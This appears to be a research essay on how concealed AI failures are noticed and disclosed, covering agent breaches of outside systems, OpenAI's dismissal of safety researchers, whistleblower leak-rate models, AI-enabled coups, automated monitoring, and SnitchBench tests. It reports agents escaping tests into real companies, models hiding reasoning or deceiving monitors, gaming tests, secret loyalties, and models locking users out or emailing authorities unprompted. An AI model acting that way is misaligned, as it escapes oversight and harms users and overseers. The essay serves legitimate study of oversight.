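OpenAI said the Medicare delay happened because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support laws requiring companies to report breaches.

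The time it takes to search billions of old runs helps explain the weeks before 12 August, when OpenAI did not know about the breach, but not the four weeks after that date.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents of this kind, together with six reports, none of which concerned Medicare. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying public disclosure makes some sense, because publicising a weakness before it is fixed invites others to exploit it. But this doesn't justify a delay in telling the system's owner, who is the only one able to fix it.

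OpenAI also said that the activity on the German wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in its report on that attack. This may well be true, but OpenAI could have disclosed the wiki incident separately.

Google's reasons were different. It thought the Gemini breaches did not need public disclosure because they had caused no damage, and it did not consider them misalignment because the model stopped once it recognised real companies. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the organisation affected. The comparison is weak, because an organisation with a bug bounty has invited people to look. Google's approach also lets developers judge the seriousness of their own failures, and outsiders cannot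 dispute those judgements if they don't know about the incidents.

Altman's own comment on the delays, which Koch quotes, was "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

### Who noticed, and who told the public

The person who first notices a failure is often not the one who makes it public, so the seven cases need two counts.

| | First to notice | First to tell the public |
|---|---|---|
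| Victim | 2 (Hugging Face, German wiki) | 2 (Hugging Face, Medicare) |
| Press | 0 | 1 (Google) |
| Outside investigator | 0 | 1 (German wiki, through Reuters) |
| Developer | 2 (Medicare, US government sites) | 3 (US government sites, Anthropic, Meta) |
| Testing firm | 1 (Google) | 0 |
| Testing firm or developer, unclear | 2 (Anthropic, Meta) | 0 |

The entries in the first column depend on what counts as noticing. The wiki's moderator saw unwanted pages and deleted them. If noticing means recognising that a developer's agents had escaped, OpenAI or the two researchers would be credited with noticing the wiki incident.

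Others noticed each of these failures before journalists did. Journalists and the outside researchers made public two failures that the developer already knew about, by its own admission or according to Reuters. In the Medicare case too, OpenAI had known for about six weeks when the prime minister spoke.

The table lists no insiders, but it probably undercounts them, as Dyck and colleagues' figures on corporate fraud did. Reuters relied on people familiar with the matter, some of whom may work at OpenAI. Someone at Google, Irregular, the three companies or the authorities presumably also told the *Wall Street Journal* about Gemini.

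The seven cases are also far from independent. The wiki takeover and the breaches by Claude, Gemini and the Medicare agent all began before July, but the public heard of none of them before Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. The attack prompted OpenAI's review, and Irregular's warning to Google came afterwards. Hugging Face had a security team that could spot an intrusion within days. If the team had missed this one, several of the other cases might still be unknown.

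None of these counts gives a rate of detection, because they leave out failures that nobody has noticed. The delays look short partly for the same reason. A failure from 2026 that was public by that November cannot have stayed hidden for more than 11 months, and the table does not yet include any that will take as long to emerge as Horizon did.

OpenAI's review could help fill this gap. Like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the attack on Hugging Face brought sudden scrutiny to a large body of past activity. If OpenAI published every incident the review found and said which ones its staff had noticed at the time, outsiders could estimate how much its ordinary monitoring had missed. The estimate would cover only one developer and leave out anything the reviewers failed to recognise. Outsiders would also have to trust OpenAI's list. Anthropic's statement to the Australian inquiry has the same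 limitation. It said that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, which outsiders could not check without access to the transcripts.

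## What happens to people inside AI companies who speak up?

Outsiders could check OpenAI's or Anthropic's account of its own incidents by asking employees, if employees felt free to answer. Most have signed confidentiality agreements, which can cover almost anything they learn at work. Some companies have also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even if it is based on public facts.

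Money makes these agreements harder to refuse. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part, and a contract can put even the vested part at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

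Confidentiality agreements stayed in place. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and asked for an anonymous way to raise them with company boards, regulators and independent experts. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A researcher who thinks a new model is getting too hard to monitor, for example, may be unable to name a law that anyone has broken.

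People who speak up also have few places to go next. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, about a petition for slower AI development. Wang guessed that its 1,386 signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Someone who falls out with one of these companies will probably apply to another where people already know what happened.

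Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate for whistleblowers, argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A company that fired someone for a legitimate reason might also struggle to convince outsiders that it had.

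### The OpenAI dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping the chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and it is one of the few ways to see why an AI agent did something. OpenAI's staff relied on it when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

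The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

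Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

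The three say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which "was my job", he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Balesni that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to his post in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it.

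On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to say clearly how employees may work with safety organisations.

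OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the letter on monitoring and remained committed to outside assessors. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement at length, including a reference to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly said what information the three mishandled.

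### Which account is more likely?

Some facts favour OpenAI. Sensitive information about Astra had apparently leaked, and the company had reason to look closely at anyone discussing model designs with outsiders on an unapproved app. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, as thezvi, a sceptic of OpenAI, concedes. The company had also tolerated open criticism. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

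However, OpenAI had approved much of the contact it now seemed to object to. In April 2024, it had also fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes he was really fired for warning the board about security.

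The deleted messages might have settled the question. Korbak reasonably calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also mean that he can't use those chats to show that he kept OpenAI's secrets. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential. Balesni has allowed for an innocent explanation, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him hopes it was a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

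The public evidence does not show why OpenAI fired them, but the effect on other employees does not depend much on the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness. But the fear makes sense even if OpenAI is right, because its staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong and so cannot be sure of avoiding it.

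On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a label that fits only loosely because the researchers say they gave outsiders nothing confidential.

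They had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop outside auditors, but on 16 November it instead announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the three still see the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and posted a warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reports that another current employee said more senior staff tended to be more concerned.

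This was useful testimony about what insiders believe, and Hubinger's support made it more credible. But it did not reveal a concealed failure, because the developers had already disclosed the incidents the colleague cited, in which AI models broke out of tests and into real companies. Coxon's case reversed the usual flow of information from insiders to the public. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that METR's published report on Hugging Face had shocked him, and he resigned days later.

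Coxon's resignation got attention. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) had already described several public resignations in February, but Coxon's may have had more influence because it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

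David Robinson left OpenAI after more than three years and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October. He had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to Financial Express, he wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack were typical of an industry working at such speed, and that OpenAI should operate more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

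Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions that Robinson also cited a recent case in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. An investigator could check a claim like that against logs, but whether a company's culture is broken is much harder to check. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar accusation about OpenAI when he sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records, which a magazine essayist cannot do.

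A person who resigns also loses access. Robinson can describe how OpenAI worked until he left, but he will not see the next incident. He thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

### Talking to reporters anonymously

On 24 November Axios reported concerns from more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they described two main problems. They said reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach the model to game the tests and get around safeguards. They also said the most advanced internal models were hiding their reasoning or giving deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while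 others thought the problems could be fixed.

If the claims about deceptive explanations are right, they describe a concealed failure of the kind Christiano imagined. With two dozen sources, Axios is unlikely to have been relying on one disgruntled employee. But those sources may have heard about the same few test results, so their accounts may not be independent. Summaries of the article give no test records, dates or rates of deception that an outsider could check.

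In their quoted replies, neither company disputed the central claims. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back releases even if doing so had downsides. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Testimony under oath would let lawmakers ask for specifics, but the witnesses would lose the anonymity that had made it safe to talk.

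Anonymous sources have sometimes given reporters more precise information. Those who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki said when OpenAI had learned of the takeover, and the edits were public. The Information's article on Astra made a specific technical claim. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but OpenAI released Astra days later and, as Koch notes, reported in its own paper that the model was harder to monitor. The Information's article also prompted a leak investigation that ended in three dismissals. Sources are probably safer when they are vaguer, because only a few people know any one precise fact and a company can question them all.

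### Warning managers

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The public did not hear the employees' warning at the time, though it may have been the most useful one of 2026. The House Democrats described the exchange in their October letter, citing the *New York Times*, and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

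That warning was specific, and it came early enough to prevent harm. OpenAI later supplied some evidence for it. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on the day of the lawmakers' letter that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack and that its new monitors had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The test was made easier by the fact that OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone, but the result still suggests that better monitoring could have given staff more than a day to intervene.

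The two employees got further than most whistleblowers in the historical cases. They noticed the problem and told people with the power to fix it, but the executives reportedly responded by discussing the schedule rather than whether the warning was true. The employees were in much the same position as Volkswagen's engineers in 2006. An internal report also gives outsiders nothing to check unless somebody makes it public.

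Current employees can also speak under their own names, as Hubinger did. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models were getting better at detecting when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). More than a thousand employees across the industry signed the July petition. AI companies evidently let employees voice a good deal of worry about AI in public, but sharing details about a particular model or incident seems much riskier.

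### How much secrecy do the companies need?

Frontier developers do have secrets worth protecting. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Spying is also a realistic worry. A few weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to The Free Press Journal. Developers also need to keep security flaws quiet until they have fixed them.

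AI companies have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to protect their model designs. If OpenAI has found a way to make models more capable and less readable, publishing the method would help rivals do the same. After The Information's article, Pachocki said that he did not want to start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic has given METR "employee-like access" but tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks.

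These arguments justify keeping weights, detailed designs and unfixed flaws secret, but they are a much weaker justification for silence about how a company behaves. Nobody could steal a model by learning that OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking their limits in May, or that executives had heard a warning about poor monitoring. Non-disparagement agreements are even harder to defend on security grounds, because confidentiality agreements already cover the secrets.

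Astra is a harder case, since even saying that a model is hard to monitor gives rivals a hint about its design. But OpenAI itself published that fact within days, and an employee could probably have told a regulator or a board member this without explaining how the technique worked.

Security can also justify rules about how people communicate. A company cannot protect information on apps it does not control, and disappearing messages make a real leak harder to trace. But a company can see who has spoken to whom on its own chat system, which makes that system a poor place to report a manager. If developers ban private channels, they need to offer one that management cannot read, much like the anonymous process the *Right to Warn* signatories asked for in 2024.

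OpenAI's new arrangements for outside assessors do not go that far. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, must hold its formal conversations on the record and work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

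Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But if an employee were the only witness to a failure and had no document to prove it, Apollo could not publish the account without OpenAI's confirmation.

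## What is lost when AI systems replace the people who would have noticed?

An employee who is the only witness to a failure is easy to identify and doubt, and AI could make such witnesses more common. When a team of engineers tests a model, several of them may see the same odd result. If AI agents run the test under one supervisor, at most one person sees it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects the technical staff who work directly with models to be the first to know about new dangers. She is writing about a hypothetical government project, but the same is probably true at a company. Replacing those staff removes the people best placed to observe a failure.

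### Why the number of witnesses matters

Suppose that N people know about a failure and that each has the same chance, r, of ever reporting it. Each stays silent with a chance of 1 − r. If they decide independently, they all stay silent with a chance of (1 − r)^N, so the chance that at least one of them reports is:

1 − (1 − r)^N

If each informed person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a concealed failure, 200 people give about an 87% chance of at least one report, while 20 people who are no more timid or loyal give only 18%. For the 20 to reach 87%, each would have to be almost ten times as likely to report.

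The 1% is an illustration, because nobody has measured r at an AI company, and the result depends heavily on its true value. If r were 10%, 20 people would still give an 88% chance, so a company could replace most of its staff without lowering the chance much. If r were 0.1%, the chance would fall from 18% with 200 people to 2% with 20, almost in proportion to the number of people.

The formula also wrongly assumes that colleagues decide independently. Everyone at OpenAI, for example, heard about the three safety researchers it fired. Suppose there is an even chance that a whole company is too frightened to speak, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report is now only 49% with 200 people and 17% with 20. Shared fear lowers that chance far more for the large group. Replacing staff may therefore lose less than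 the simple formula suggests, because a frightened workforce was already less likely to report a failure.

N should count only people who know enough to recognise the failure, and they may be a small share of employees. At OpenAI, the team that saw the agents' message board knew more than the leaders who later handled the compromised server. If AI replaces people whose jobs never let them see the problem, the company loses no witnesses.

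Finally, r may change as the group shrinks, but nobody knows whether it would rise or fall. People in a crowd can assume that somebody else will speak, so one of three witnesses may feel more responsible than one of 300. But a company can question three people much more easily, and the people it keeps may be senior staff with the most equity to lose.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model that includes time. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come out quickly. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a secret, and that leaks happen at random at some average rate. The probability L that the secret is out after t years is then:

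L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that any one person leaks in a given year, so φ is the earlier formula applied to a single year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the mass surveillance of internet users by the National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest value of p consistent with this.

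| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest, and the difference matters for groups the size of an AI team. At the lowest rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the FBI's rate, the highest, about 21 people could. If 200 people know the secret, the chance of a leak in any one year is 0.08% at the lowest rate and nearly 5% at the highest. If 20 people know it, both chances are about a tenth as large.

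Grimes deliberately used large headcounts. His figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew about it, the estimated leak rate per person would be 100 times higher. Using low estimates lets him show that huge conspiracies would fail even if people were very good at keeping secrets, but it makes the numbers much less useful for predicting whether someone at an AI company would speak up.

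The estimate is also biased upward, because all three secrets came out. Including secrets that nobody leaked would lower it. Grimes concedes this, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset the bias.

The 2016 paper also contains a mathematical mistake. For a secret whose keepers gradually die, it calculates that the probability of exposure rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, published a correction. Grimes's 2021 version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the yearly risk with an integral, L = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt), so the probability can only rise. Both versions give the same answer when the number of people stays constant, so the mistake does not affect the leak rates in the table.

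The later version still has a smaller problem. It treats φ as the expected number of leaks per year, but φ is a probability and cannot exceed one. In the model, even a secret known to a million people therefore takes about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The error is negligible for secrets known to a few hundred people.

The assumption that one leak is enough is harder to defend. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors from 1992 to 1997, and they ignored him. Alan Bates and Dan McCrum also spent years saying things that turned out to be true. Since Grimes dates each secret from its eventual exposure, his p combines how willing people are to talk with how likely others are to listen.

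Grimes concludes that secrets probably last because few people know them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet. This conclusion does not depend much on the exact leak rate, and it is the part of his argument that matters most for AI. When a company automates its work, fewer people know what it is doing, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

Layoffs might make concealed failures easier to detect for a while, because people who lose their jobs to AI still remember what they saw and may feel less loyal. But their knowledge soon goes out of date.

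### Leaders would need fewer accomplices

Staff are a check on their bosses as well as on machines. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue this for the most extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power by force has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs and would obey one leader, the leader would no longer need anyone else's support.

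Kulveit and colleagues worry that the human check could disappear without anyone intending it, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who would want it gone. The paper describes three ways such people could seize power. A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leader of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty that pass security tests and act on that loyalty after an army or a government has started to use them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

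The same reasoning applies to much smaller abuses. Volkswagen needed engineers to write the software that cheated on emissions tests, and those engineers became witnesses. A manager who could ask AI agents to write such software might not need to tell another person, unless the agents refused or reported the request. Similarly, an executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model today would probably need help from several researchers, any of whom could object or talk.

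The argument depends on AI that can do nearly all of an organisation's work and also does what its leader wants. The agents of 2026 do not clearly meet either condition. Agents that break into outside companies during a test would be risky to rely on for concealing anything. But a leader could hide a particular document or test result by replacing only the few people who would have seen it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI projects set rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to their best systems with several parties. Audits and shared access would give more people a chance to notice something wrong.

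### How far has replacement gone?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

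Research is moving in the same direction. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, doing large parts under close human direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

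These figures show that each Anthropic employee is responsible for more work, so fewer people know about each piece of it. They don't show that Anthropic has fewer employees.

The figures are also self-reported. Anthropic built the research index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's own caveats that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

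METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So AI has still only partly replaced staff, even at a company that uses it heavily.

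A company's own figures can also be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. Staff estimates can be too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Personal productivity is different from the pace of model improvement, but the gap between a 12-fold increase in the first and a twofold increase in the second is a good reason to be careful with the polls.

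Readers cannot fully check METR's estimate either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others go faster.

### Staff who see only summaries

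People who keep their jobs may come to know less about the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That person would have come to know the code intimately. Someone who supervises the same work in a fraction of the time has to rely heavily on test results and on Claude's account of what it did.

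Careful review could close some of this gap, but people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that led to past incidents on claude.ai. However, a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may fail to notice some of that model's mistakes.

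Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows how little of their activity reaches a person. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week go to a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts. If that figure covers the same activity, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and about one in every one to two million goes to a person.

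Fifty well-chosen transcripts could be more useful than thousands of random ones, and engineers also see the output of the agents they direct. But because the monitors choose the fifty, the humans at the end of the process have little chance of finding a kind of failure that the monitors do not detect.

Staff may also see less of each other's work. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, which created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, and using it creates no favour to repay. Those favours were accidental oversight, because a second person saw the work. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

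### Could anything make up for the lost witnesses?

Logs are the strongest reason for optimism. People on a human team forget what happened and may delete their messages, while a good log records what each agent did and when. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of old runs. Logs can also make a lone witness more credible, as documents did for Pav Gill at Wirecard, and an employee with access to an agent's log might need only one file to support their account.

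However, the company owns the logs and decides who can search them, how long to keep them and whether to publish what they contain. Someone also has to check them, and OpenAI did not do so until the attack on Hugging Face forced it to. Even then, a log may not show why an agent acted, especially if models write down less of their reasoning, as OpenAI reported of Astra. Logs can replace much of what witnesses remember, but they cannot replace a witness's ability to tell someone without the company's permission.

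AI systems may also leave fewer staff who each see more of the work. Anthropic says that its people now cover a broader range of work. This might have helped in the historical cases, where different people held different pieces of the proof. A supervisor who can see a whole project might connect a strange test result with a strange server log when two specialists in separate teams would not. A broader view may help someone recognise a failure, but it does not give them more courage to report it. Anthropic's review bottleneck also suggests that as staff cover more work, they are checking it less closely.

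People outside the company will still feel the effects of its failures, however few employees it has. Subpostmasters noticed the shortfalls in their accounts without help from Fujitsu's staff. Automation can even strengthen this kind of detection, as Hugging Face's AI tools did.

Victims are a much less reliable check on failures that do not visibly hurt anyone yet. Services Australia did not notice that an agent had broken into its portal, and no outsider could feel the effects of an unreleased model that hides its reasoning. Victims also notice too late to prevent the harm, whereas the two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack that Hugging Face detected.

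## Would an AI system report wrongdoing itself?

AI systems that replace employees have access to much of what those employees would have seen. An agent that runs a company's tests and reads its files may come across evidence of a concealed failure before any person does. In experiments, some models have sent such evidence to regulators and journalists without being asked.

### Experiments with invented crimes

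This behaviour became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and risks. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that the model would frequently take "very bold action" when it had command-line access, its users were doing something egregiously wrong, and its instructions included a phrase like "take initiative". The model might lock the users out of their systems or send bulk emails to the media and law enforcement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a test set at a fictional drug company, in which the model found signs of manipulated clinical-trial data and sent detailed documentation to the US Food and Drug Administration, the SEC and a newsroom.

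Anthropic also used an automated auditor, an AI agent posing as a user, to look for bad behaviour in 414 conversations with each of four Claude models. A classifier searched these conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found them in 58 conversations with Opus 4 (14%), compared with 45 for Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These figures include drastic actions other than whistleblowing, so they don't show how often the models reported wrongdoing. Anthropic also warned that the absolute scores depended on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios, since a model can report wrongdoing only in scenarios that contain it.

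Theo Browne, a software developer, built SnitchBench to run the same kind of test on other companies' models. The model works for a fictional company, Veridian Healthcare, that is falsifying drug trial results, as described in dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*. It reads four increasingly incriminating internal documents and can use email or a command line. Willison (2025) recreated the test in *How often do LLMs snitch?* and thought it showed that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* relays Browne's claim that xAI's model would always report suspected wrongdoing.

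Browne documents his results on GitHub. A forum post by Martelletti, *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?*, reports some of them: Opus 4 contacted the authorities in 90% of runs, while Grok 4 contacted them in every run and the media in 80%. These second-hand figures should be treated with caution. Martelletti calls the instructions neutral, but writes that they told models to act "in the interest of public welfare". A model that emails a regulator after reading that may simply be following instructions. The same doubt applies to Opus 4 when it is told to "take initiative".

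### What newer models do

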